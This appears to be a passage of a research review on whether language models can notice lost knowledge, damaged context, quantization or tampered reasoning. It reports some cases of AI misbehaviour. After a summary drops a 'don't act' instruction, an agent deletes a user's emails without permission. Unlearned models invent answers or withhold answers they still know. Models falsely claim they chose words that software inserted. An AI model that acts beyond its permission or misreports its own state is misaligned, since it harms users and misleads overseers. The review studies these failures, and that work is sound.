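*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called "honest ignorance", which requires a model's answers to faithfully reflect the information it retains. A model that has lost a fact should report that the fact is missing instead of inventing a substitute, and it should keep answering questions about everything else. When forced to choose between several answers, it also shouldn't consistently rank the right one last, because that would reveal that the information is still there.

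Spurious forgetting complicates this standard, because "what the model knows" can mean what it can answer now or what its weights still hold:

| State of the knowledge | What happens when a user asks | What brief retraining on related questions does | A correct self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | The model fails | Doesn't bring the fact back | "I don't know this" |
| Stored but out of reach | The model fails | Brings the fact back | "I can't answer this now, but I may still have the information" |
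| Stored but withheld | The model refuses | May bring the answer back | "I won't answer this" |

A user should have the same low confidence in an answer whether the model has lost the relevant fact or still stores it but can't retrieve it. The difference matters to a developer, who could restore access to a stored fact with little effort. A model would have difficulty distinguishing the two cases itself, because the test that separates them changes its weights. It could try rephrasing the question, since Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prompt restored lost abilities. But if rephrasing failed, the fact might be gone or might still be stored.

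### Signals of not knowing

Fine-tuning can also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model can still tell when it doesn't know an answer but no longer says so. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions. Afterwards, it more often made up answers to unanswerable questions. They then trained linear probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the same probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Its willingness to admit ignorance also recovered substantially after only 60 steps of training on suitable examples.

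Their repair returns selected neurons to their original values, with a small correction to fit the rest of the fine-tuned model. On questions about things that don't exist, the gap between the model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 points. On questions with false premises, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points, even though the main score improved from 57 to 68. Refusing in general can raise that score, since another method scored 67 while refusing answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

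The probes show that a signal of not knowing can survive fine-tuning, but not that it updates when knowledge is lost. A question with a false premise is unanswerable for any model, fine-tuned or not, so the signal didn't need to change. To detect a new deficit, a model would need a signal that changes when it can no longer answer a question it once could.

### "Brain rot" from social media posts

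Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial but popular text damages a model's abilities. They trained four models on posts from Twitter. The junk text consisted of short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the control text of long posts with none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. Afterwards, every model had the same brief instruction tuning. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the models prompted to reason step by step:

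| Model | Original | After control text | After junk text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3% | 38.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 86.4% |

The widely quoted fall from 72.1% to 57.2% is the largest of the four, but the gap is smaller when junk is compared with other training data. Llama scored 66.6% after training on ordinary web text and 66.8% after training on a random sample of tweets, both about 9 points higher than after training on junk.

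The junk-trained Llama gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers by one count and 75% by another. Instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, recovered only part of the loss and left Llama 17.3 points below the baseline. This doesn't prove the ability was erased, because the examples were general-purpose, whereas Zheng and colleagues retrained their model on the same kind of question as the test.

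Xing and colleagues also compared the damaged Llama's criticism of its own answers with criticism from GPT-4o-mini. The critic checked each answer for a list of typical reasoning failures, and Llama then revised the answer. Llama skipped less of its reasoning with either critic. But when it criticised itself, it made more errors than with no criticism, because it failed to find the factual and logical mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, its answers improved, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as often as the original model. The paper shows these error rates only in a chart.

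The researchers conclude that the damage left the model unable to identify its own failures. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can lose an ability and be unable to find the resulting mistakes even when told what to look for. It doesn't show that the junk text caused Llama's inability to find its mistakes, because the comparison doesn't include the original Llama criticising its own answers, and it may have done that badly too. GPT-4o-mini could also supply facts and reasoning that Llama lacked. The researchers didn't measure whether Llama's confidence fell with its scores.

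### Following a rule without stating it

Training can also give a model a new habit that it doesn't mention when asked. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompts never mentioned a rule. Agarwal then asked about 100 new dishes, and also tested a version trained by reinforcement learning, which earned more reward the more of the five ingredients it left out:

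| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Forbidden ingredients it names as ones it would avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it names at least one of the five as something a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row helps explain the second. The training that created the habit also seems to have interfered with reporting it, because the model became less likely to produce words like "garlic" in any context, including a list of the ingredients it avoids.

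The trained model almost never named the five ingredients, even though it nearly always avoided them, and this is a stronger result than the fall from 0.48 to 0.16. The untrained model had no rule to report, so its 0.48 only reflects ingredients it happened to name. A perfect score would be below 5, because the question asked for ingredients a traditional chef would use in the dish, and many dishes don't call for all five.

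Agarwal added 20 examples, about 2% of the training data, in which the model described its own rule. The reporting score stayed at 0.16. Rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients itself but including them when describing a chef's cooking also failed, and the model went back to using them almost everywhere.

Agarwal argues that the model hadn't lost all access to the rule, because its direct answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient would give 77.4%. But a model following the rule would avoid all five ingredients in 90% of dishes, so it would leave out garlic at least that often. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in this comparison, so the model that wrote them doesn't seem to have been following the rule. The 87.8% is therefore weak evidence about what the trained model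 could report. The experiment also covers only one small model and one harmless subject.

### Self-assessment of deliberately removed knowledge

Few researchers have measured a model's confidence in the abilities it lost during further training. A direct test would select the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and compare its confidence on them at both points. The closest experiments are on unlearning, in which developers deliberately remove knowledge such as private data or information about biological weapons.

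Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on that subject towards a random direction. RMU removed the knowledge effectively, but the model didn't become more likely to admit ignorance. The original model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.85% of the questions, and the RMU model on 1.36%. The RMU model often made up an answer instead, and in one case invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks.

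The researchers then trained the RMU model to say "I don't know". It did so for 63% of the questions, but when they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, it maintained that answer for only 26%. The same kind of training made a model that still had the knowledge refuse to answer, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed high, so it was withholding answers it could still give.

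Another family of methods directly lowers the probability of the original answers. Models modified this way often chose "I don't know" when Gu and colleagues added it as option E in a multiple-choice test. They chose option E at similarly high rates when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California", which suggests that choosing "I don't know" may not have reflected awareness of the loss. When the researchers shuffled the options, one of these models chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

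These models also put nearly all their probability on a few first tokens, more so than the original model. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model becoming more confident on questions about knowledge it had lost. But the method also damaged the models' general knowledge and their ability to follow instructions, so this result may be weak evidence about milder changes.

Gu and colleagues got better results by pushing activations on the removed subject towards a direction associated with refusal. The RMU model then refused 61% of the questions at first and 45% in both rounds. With a different unlearning method, the figures were 64% and 63%. Chen and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text to admit ignorance about invented people. The teacher was a copy of the model that was told in its prompt that the information was unavailable. In both studies, the developers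 chose what to remove and trained the model to refuse questions about it, so the model could learn to recognise the subject without checking whether it could still answer.

Chen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether their models behave as if they lack the removed information. After training, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered only 1.7% of multiple-choice questions about the removed people, down from 49%. Random guessing among a few options would score much higher. Unless that figure counts refusals as wrong answers, the model seems to be avoiding the right option, which would require it to retain some information about which option is right.

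## Damage to the context a model works from

If someone deletes a page from a contract, a model's review of it may get worse even though the model is unchanged, and restoring the page restores the model's performance. A model could also notice this kind of damage by reading carefully, because a garbled sentence or a jump from page 6 to page 8 appears in the text it reads, while rounding of its weights does not. If whoever deleted the page also renumbered the others, the text may contain no sign of the deletion.

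### Why a clean deletion leaves no trace

The software around a model often deletes text from its context on purpose, because the model can take in only a limited amount at once. When a long task exceeds the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary or a selection, which developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model never receives the discarded information again in that session.

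*KVMem* (2026) describes the problem formally. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose Ana told an assistant not to touch her payroll files, Ben gave no such instruction, and the summaries of their conversations are identical. The model then computes the same probabilities for both users, so it is just as likely to warn Ben about a missing instruction as it is to warn Ana. It could tell both that summaries sometimes leave things out, but that is general knowledge and doesn't depend on what happened to Ana's instruction.

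In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced the conversation history, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The model then deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

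Summaries also lose instructions in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had set 269 constraints before a summary. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A model can recover what to build from the files it has already written, which don't show what the user had told it not to do.

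### Comparing a text with its original

The best time to catch an omission is right after the summary is written, while the original still exists to compare it with. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this comparison in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed 14 models the original and the shortened version together, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists a line that is still there.

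The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%. When the researchers inserted extra lines into the poems instead of removing lines, all three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each piece of earlier text contributes to a model's next token. A missing line has no tokens to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a model that receives only a summary has a harder task, because it has no original to compare the summary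 with.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same difficulty when models check clinical notes, and points out that a checker can't add a placeholder without already knowing where the gap is. An automated search for better instructions found a different solution, in which the judge lists what a note should contain and looks for each item. Software could do something similar for compaction by listing the user's instructions beforehand and checking that each one appears in the summary.

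### Length and competing statements

Adding text can also reduce accuracy. Researchers call the decline of models on long inputs context rot, and they disagree about how much of it comes from length itself. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five small models on finding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. The share of attention that this sentence gets is:

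share = weight of the sentence ÷ total weight of all the text

Suppose the sentence has a weight of 100 and 1,000 unrelated words have a weight of 0.01 each. The sentence then has 100 ÷ 110, or 91%, of the total weight. Adding two similar sentences with weights of 90 each reduces its share to 100 ÷ 290, or 34%.

Liu's measurements follow this pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B found a river's code in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text at least 96% of the time. When the neutral text was replaced with sentences in the same format as the one giving the code, accuracy fell to 11–21%. In shorter texts, most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text marks which code is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The most useful response would be to point out the contradiction, but Liu measured only the probability of the intended code.

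Larger models vary in how much their performance drops as inputs get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, and several lost more than 40% of their scores for retrieval or question answering when the longest inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found no statistically significant drop in two models' accuracy on a set of puzzles when it added other, unsolved puzzles to the input, increasing it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%.

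### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy and raise its confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested became less accurate. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning was half as long. A closer analysis of Qwen3-32B found that its reasoning shortened most after it had found a first answer, when it would normally check its work.

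To measure confidence, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written on easier maths problems, removed the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The table shows how often it chose the highest confidence level:

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Asked without extra text | Asked with 128 extra tokens | Asked with 16,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
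| Without extra text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With a long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Each row uses the same reasoning, so the rise from left to right can't come from better solutions. In the first column, where the extra text was absent, the model was less confident in the reasoning it had written with Shakespeare present, which suggests that it could still recognise weaker work. Asking about the reasoning in a fresh conversation might therefore give a more useful answer. However, the accuracy losses above come from other models and harder problems, so they don't show how far Qwen3-32B's confidence was from its accuracy.

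Removing the irrelevant text also made rechecking more effective. The researchers took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written with Shakespeare's plays in its context and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the context, and to 71.8% when they were removed. It was 72.7% when the plays had never been there.

Other experiments found that confidence does fall. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten a search system had retrieved, accuracy and certainty both dropped sharply on two of three tasks for most of the systems tested. False information is more dangerous than irrelevant information because it can lead models to give wrong answers with high confidence, as *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found.

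Models' confidence also fell too little in *Last Step Matters* (2026), which studied agents, models that work through a task in many steps. Halfway through, the agents' average stated confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, the context contained more evidence of how the work was going, including the agents' own mistakes, but their confidence had fallen only to 65%, still 34 points above their success rate.

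A model's own earlier text can make its confidence less reliable even within a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the calibration error of token probabilities rose from about 20 points near the start of long answers to over 50 near the end. This result alone doesn't establish that the models became overconfident, because calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

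### Giving up, refusing and inventing answers

The best evidence that models can express their difficulties on long tasks comes from web searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions that could take dozens of searches. As the search histories grew, accuracy fell sharply, and the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers while admitting that they were unsure. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 answered correctly in 33.8% of runs, gave up or gave an openly unsure wrong answer in 58.2%, and gave a confident wrong answer in the remaining 8%.

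These admissions probably reflect the failed searches recorded in the context. Among runs of similar length, the models gave up or expressed uncertainty more often when more steps had made no progress. When the researchers replaced long histories with summaries, GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or answering with doubt fell from 58.2% to 1.4%. Its accuracy rose to 49.0%, but 41.6% of runs ended without an answer, typically because the model ran out of turns while still searching. The summaries also removed much of the evidence that might have led it to report failure.

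A model can also correctly report a failure but give the wrong reason for it. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models about an invented world described in up to 512,000 tokens. Recall was nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67–87% of the questions correctly, depending on how the text was formatted. When it answered wrongly with one format, it said three-quarters of the time that it couldn't answer because it had insufficient information, although the text contained the answer.

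In 5,760 tests, none of the five models invented an answer to a question about a fact missing from the text. But they also refused more questions in general as they approached their limits, so their refusals don't show that they had checked for the fact and found it missing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found the opposite pattern in models with public weights, which invented more answers as inputs grew longer. The best of 35 models invented answers to 1.2% of such questions at 32,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle the length invented answers to more than 10%.

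### Words swapped while a model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice when software changes their answer as they write it. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "lantern", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 models with public weights, using 100 factual questions, 100 random words and the phrase "Mandela effect", which refers to shared false memories. The models had no warning. Three of the 19 also judged all the replies by majority vote.

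Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model had given to a token. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 2.30. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in a normal answer for all 19 models, but this had little to do with whether they mentioned the problem:

| Model | Rise in surprisal | Remarked on the odd word | Became incoherent or fixated on it | Stated that a word had been switched |
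|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 0.0% |

Across all the models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been switched. Models that remarked on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. A typo is a reasonable guess because typos are much more common than tampering, but the models had no basis for claiming that they had chosen the word.

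The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected tampering, because strange text is harder to continue whoever wrote it. Cetoli also compared surprisal on the tokens after each swap with the average for a whole normal answer. The word after "the" is often a noun, which is relatively hard to predict, so some of the rise might have appeared without any swap.

The test also made the change hard to describe, because software replaced "the" in the models' explanations too. Qwen2.5-32B wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Models could still have reported that some word kept changing, but almost none did.

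### Edited reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about tampering with their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers edited half of the chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested four models with public weights on science, general-knowledge and maths questions.

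The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have edited the reasoning. With a warning, they usually did only modestly better, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were not significantly above chance.

The researchers then told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On the general-knowledge questions, the models found an irrelevant extra step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time. In the earlier yes-or-no test, replacing the irrelevant step with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the rest lowered accuracy to well below chance. The models seem to have noticed text that looked out of place, which a clean deletion doesn't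 leave behind.

The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This may be because the researchers supplied the reasoning as text, so a model had no separate memory of writing the original and could only judge whether the text looked like something it would write. The researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models this way because their developers don't let users insert reasoning.

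### A document split among several models

A model may also lack part of a document because software has divided the work among several agents. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, placing the conflicting statements in distant sections. In a contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another sent some to a court in Tokyo. Ten systems reviewed the documents, first with one agent reading everything and then with five agents reading different sections, whose findings were combined into one report.

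Nine of the ten systems missed 21–38% of the contradictions when one agent read the whole document, and 74–100% when five agents divided it. The tenth missed nearly all of them either way. The section labels given to the agents mistakenly didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected this for one model and two documents, and dividing the documents still lowered detection from 87.5% to 15.0%.

Fukui also read the agents' private notes and argues that in some runs they saw the problem but didn't treat it as worth reporting. He compares this to anosodiaphoria, or unconcern about a known deficit. In the main example, Claude Opus 4.7 reported none of the contract's four contradictions. One agent wrote in its private notes that the cap, the warranty and the ownership terms "all fail toward the same party", and another described the contract as "not balanced".

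These notes don't support Fukui's reading. In them, the agents call the contract one-sided, but the planted defects were contradictions, and a contract can favour one party in every clause without contradicting itself. In the quoted notes, the agents mention the liability cap, but not the clause that cancels it or the conflict between Singapore and Tokyo. They may not have noticed the contradictions. Better evidence would be an agent naming a contradiction in a private note and then leaving it out of a report.

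Fukui also promises a second example of unconcern but doesn't describe it. Fukui couldn't measure how common the pattern was, because an AI judge's precision ranged from 17% to 50% and a keyword search did no better. Even a clear example would involve unconcern about defects in a contract, whereas patients with anosodiaphoria are unconcerned about their own deficits.

In 38 of 120 runs, the agents pointed out that their section labels didn't match the document. They were not significantly better at finding the contradictions in those runs than in the other 82.

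## Whether a quantized model can tell that it is quantized

Rounding doesn't appear in the text a model reads, so a quantized model could detect it only through its effects on the model's activations or answers. Izawa and colleagues tested both possibilities by asking models about themselves, looking for traces of quantization that a model could use, and then training models to use them.

### Asking the models

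The four models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-27B-IT and Qwen3-32B, where the number before "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. The researchers stored each model at 8 bits and at 4 bits, using GPTQ, AWQ and simple rounding to the nearest level (RTN). AWQ uses sample text to find and protect the most important weights. The researchers usually set the rounding levels separately for each group of 128 weights, but also made GPTQ versions of the two smaller models with groups of 64 and 256.

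Each model answered three questions: whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they used 16, 8 or 4 bits. The researchers wrote 240 versions of each question by combining different introductions, instructions and answer formats, and each model answered every version three times. One version told the model there was a 50% chance it had been modified and offered "no modification" as option A and "some internal modification" as option B. Others reversed the options, in case a model favoured one letter. The models had to give the letter before explaining it, with hidden reasoning switched off.

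The models couldn't reliably report whether they were quantized. Even the 16-bit versions made mistakes, so their answers serve as the baseline for the quantized versions. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, while Llama and Qwen3-32B changed little. Results at 4 bits also varied widely between quantization methods.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that the changes at 4 bits come from a severe loss of performance, not from awareness of it, but their test scores don't fit this explanation well. The 4-bit versions of Qwen3-8B lost an average of only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. The 4-bit versions of Qwen3-32B lost an average of 15.7 points, mostly because the RTN version lost 43.3. Yet the 32B model's answers about quantization barely changed on average.

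The question about modification is also ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is already a fine-tuned version of another model, so a report of internal modification is arguably correct even from a 16-bit copy.

### Showing the models their own answers

Some patients with anosognosia become aware of their paralysis when they watch a video of themselves. To imitate this, Izawa and colleagues put a general question and the model's own answer into the conversation, then asked the same three questions. The models did not consistently improve.

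The video gave patients much better evidence, because a motionless arm contradicted their claim that it could move. A fluent paragraph from a 4-bit model doesn't contradict a claim that the model is unimpaired, unless the model is given evidence that the answer is wrong or shown what the 16-bit version would have written. A closer equivalent would be to show the model a sum it got wrong alongside the correct result.

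The text also appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply. This could matter because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

### Traces in text and in activations

A quantized model might fail to report that it is quantized because quantization leaves no trace, or because the trace doesn't affect its answers. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues trained linear probes to tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart. They used GPTQ with a group size of 128 for quantization.

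To test whether the text alone reveals quantization, the researchers collected each version's answers to 3,000 questions, ran them through the 16-bit model, and trained probes on its average activations to identify which version produced each answer. The probes were correct just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma, the probe correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit texts, 36.7% of the 16-bit texts and 29.8% of the 8-bit texts. With 1,350 texts in each test, guessing would rarely score above about 36%, so 4-bit quantization probably leaves a weak trace in the text.

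The activations gave a much clearer result. The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts and trained probes to identify the version from its activations at the last token. Accuracy was 33% at the first stage, which turns tokens into numbers, because that stage was not quantized and its activations were identical in all three versions. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% through the rest of the model.

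An activation vector is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. A probe that used only the arrow's length reached about 60% at best, while one that used only its direction did as well as one that used both. Quantization therefore shifts activations in a particular direction rather than just making them larger or smaller.

### What the probe has and the model lacks

The probe was trained on labelled activations from all three versions, whereas a quantized model has access only to its own activations. This could explain why the probe succeeds and the model fails.

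The rounding errors in a quantized model's weights are the same on every prompt, so they probably shift the activations in a similar way each time. Suppose one activation value is always between 0.49 and 0.51 in the 16-bit model and between 0.52 and 0.54 in the 4-bit version. A probe trained on examples from both can tell them apart every time with a cut-off at 0.515. But in the 4-bit model the value is always around 0.53, and nothing in that model indicates that this is unusually high.

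Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that the versions consistently differ, as expected of models with different weights. It doesn't show that a single version contains the information that it is quantized. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models lack the circuitry to read the signal, but the models may also lack a normal state to compare it with.

A model's later layers might serve as a substitute for a reference. They were trained on the output of unrounded earlier layers, so abnormal activations might affect them in a recognisable way. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found that models can detect some disturbances. They disturbed the activations for one sentence, either adding random noise or setting randomly chosen values to zero, and asked eight models whether this had happened. When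 nothing had changed, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time for noise and 66% for zeroed values.

In that experiment, however, the rest of the prompt was undisturbed and could serve as a comparison. Quantization affects every token in the same way, and its errors may be much smaller than the noise. Fornasiere and colleagues list testing quantization as future work.

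Someone outside the model can solve the problem by keeping a copy of the original. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a model is secretly running a cheaper version. Their test works like this:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the company and gets one answer.
2. The auditor's own copy of the original model answers the same prompt many times.
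3. The auditor scores every answer by how likely its words are according to the original model, and ranks the company's answer among the others.
4. The auditor repeats this for many prompts. If both models are the same, the company's answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the ranks bunch up, the models differ.

This test detected a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B more reliably than two existing methods did. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that an auditor can distinguish 4-bit from 16-bit models, but that success depends on the model and the prompts. Detecting quantization from text is much harder without the original model's answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the text classifiers they tested did little better than guessing.

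### Training a model to compare texts

Izawa and colleagues next trained the 16-bit models to recognise text from quantized versions. A model read one text and named the precision it was generated at, or read two or three and picked the one generated at a given precision. The table averages the four models' results. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement over guessing that they achieved, calculated as (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

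| What the model saw | Guessing | Before training | After training | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 33% | 34% | 38% | 6% |
| Two texts | 50% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| Three texts, one at each precision | 33% | 36% | 62% | 43% |

When given three texts, the trained models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but were right about the other two less than half the time. A judge that always identified the 4-bit text and guessed between the other two would score 67%, so recognising 4-bit text can account for nearly all of the 62% score.

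Izawa and colleagues conclude that models can learn to detect degraded text by comparison, but a model could find the 4-bit text without noticing that it was worse. Every version chose its most likely token at each step, so the 16-bit and 8-bit versions probably often wrote the same or nearly the same answer. The researchers discarded a question only if all three answers were identical, so the trained model could often succeed by picking the answer that differed most from the other two. That method doesn't work with only two texts, which may be why accuracy was lower in that case.

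The models that learned this task were also undamaged, so the experiment shows what an intact model can learn about text from its quantized versions. It does not test whether a quantized model could recognise its own decline.

### Training one adapter on all three versions

The clearest success came from training on activations. Izawa and colleagues attached the same LoRA adapter to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and trained it to give the correct number of bits. Training minimised this loss:

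L(θ) = −(1 ÷ 3K) × Σₘ Σₚ [average over t of log π(yₜ | xₘ, y₍earlier₎; Wₚ, θ)]

Here θ stands for the adapter's weights, K for the number of prompts, xₘ for one prompt, and Wₚ for the model's fixed weights at precision p (16, 8 or 4 bits). The tokens yₜ spell out the correct label, such as "8-bit", and π is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. The researchers give the same prompt to all three versions, measure how low a probability each version assigns to its own correct label, and average the results.

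Because the prompt is always the same, the adapter can reduce the loss only by using differences between the versions' activations. Suppose each label is a single token. An adapter that couldn't tell the versions apart would do best by giving each label a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. An adapter that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11.

Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even with question wordings the adapter hadn't seen in training. As a control, the researchers repeated the training for two of the models, using three identical 16-bit copies of each labelled as different precisions. Accuracy never rose above chance, so the adapter in the original runs must have been using the effects of quantization.

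The adapter did not learn to recognize quantization in general, though. When the researchers applied it to AWQ and RTN versions, it labelled all the 8-bit ones as 16-bit. Accuracy also dropped sharply for GPTQ versions with groups of 64 or 256 weights instead of 128. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem. A different method or group size produces different rounding errors, which probably shift the activations in a different direction from the one the adapter learned.

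The trained models also failed to connect the label with its meaning. They answered the original questions about bit-width more accurately after training, with Qwen3-8B above 80%. But they also said yes more often when asked whether they were modified or quantized, at every precision, including 16 bits. The training also made their answers to general questions too short and slightly lowered their test scores.

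### A bit-width is not a lost ability

As in the Finnish health-records results, the number of bits was a poor guide to what these models had lost. The table shows some of the changes in their test scores, including scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks:

| Quantized version | Change on MMLU-Pro | Change on BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, 8 bits, GPTQ | −0.2 points | None |
| Gemma-3-27B, 8 bits, AWQ | −18.8 points | −23.1 points |
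| Gemma-3-27B, 4 bits, GPTQ | −2.8 points | −1.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits, GPTQ | −1.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits, RTN | −43.3 points | −3.9 points |

Apart from Gemma with AWQ, no 8-bit version's score changed by more than 0.6 points on either test. Their reports of 16-bit weights were wrong, but the term anosognosia doesn't fit these models because they had no measurable deficit. It would better fit the 8-bit AWQ version of Gemma, which lost about 20 points. The adapter labelled every 8-bit AWQ version as 16-bit, so it would have labelled this one as unquantized too.

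A quantized model can score the same as the original even if it fails some questions the original got right, because it may get as many others right that the original failed. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measured how much the two versions' correct answers overlapped and found that behaviour diverged even under moderate quantization.

Allowing the models to reason might also have changed the results. A model could then have tried some problems and checked its work before answering, although it still wouldn't have had a copy of its original activations for comparison. It might have found evidence of a deficit this way if it could still recognise its mistakes.

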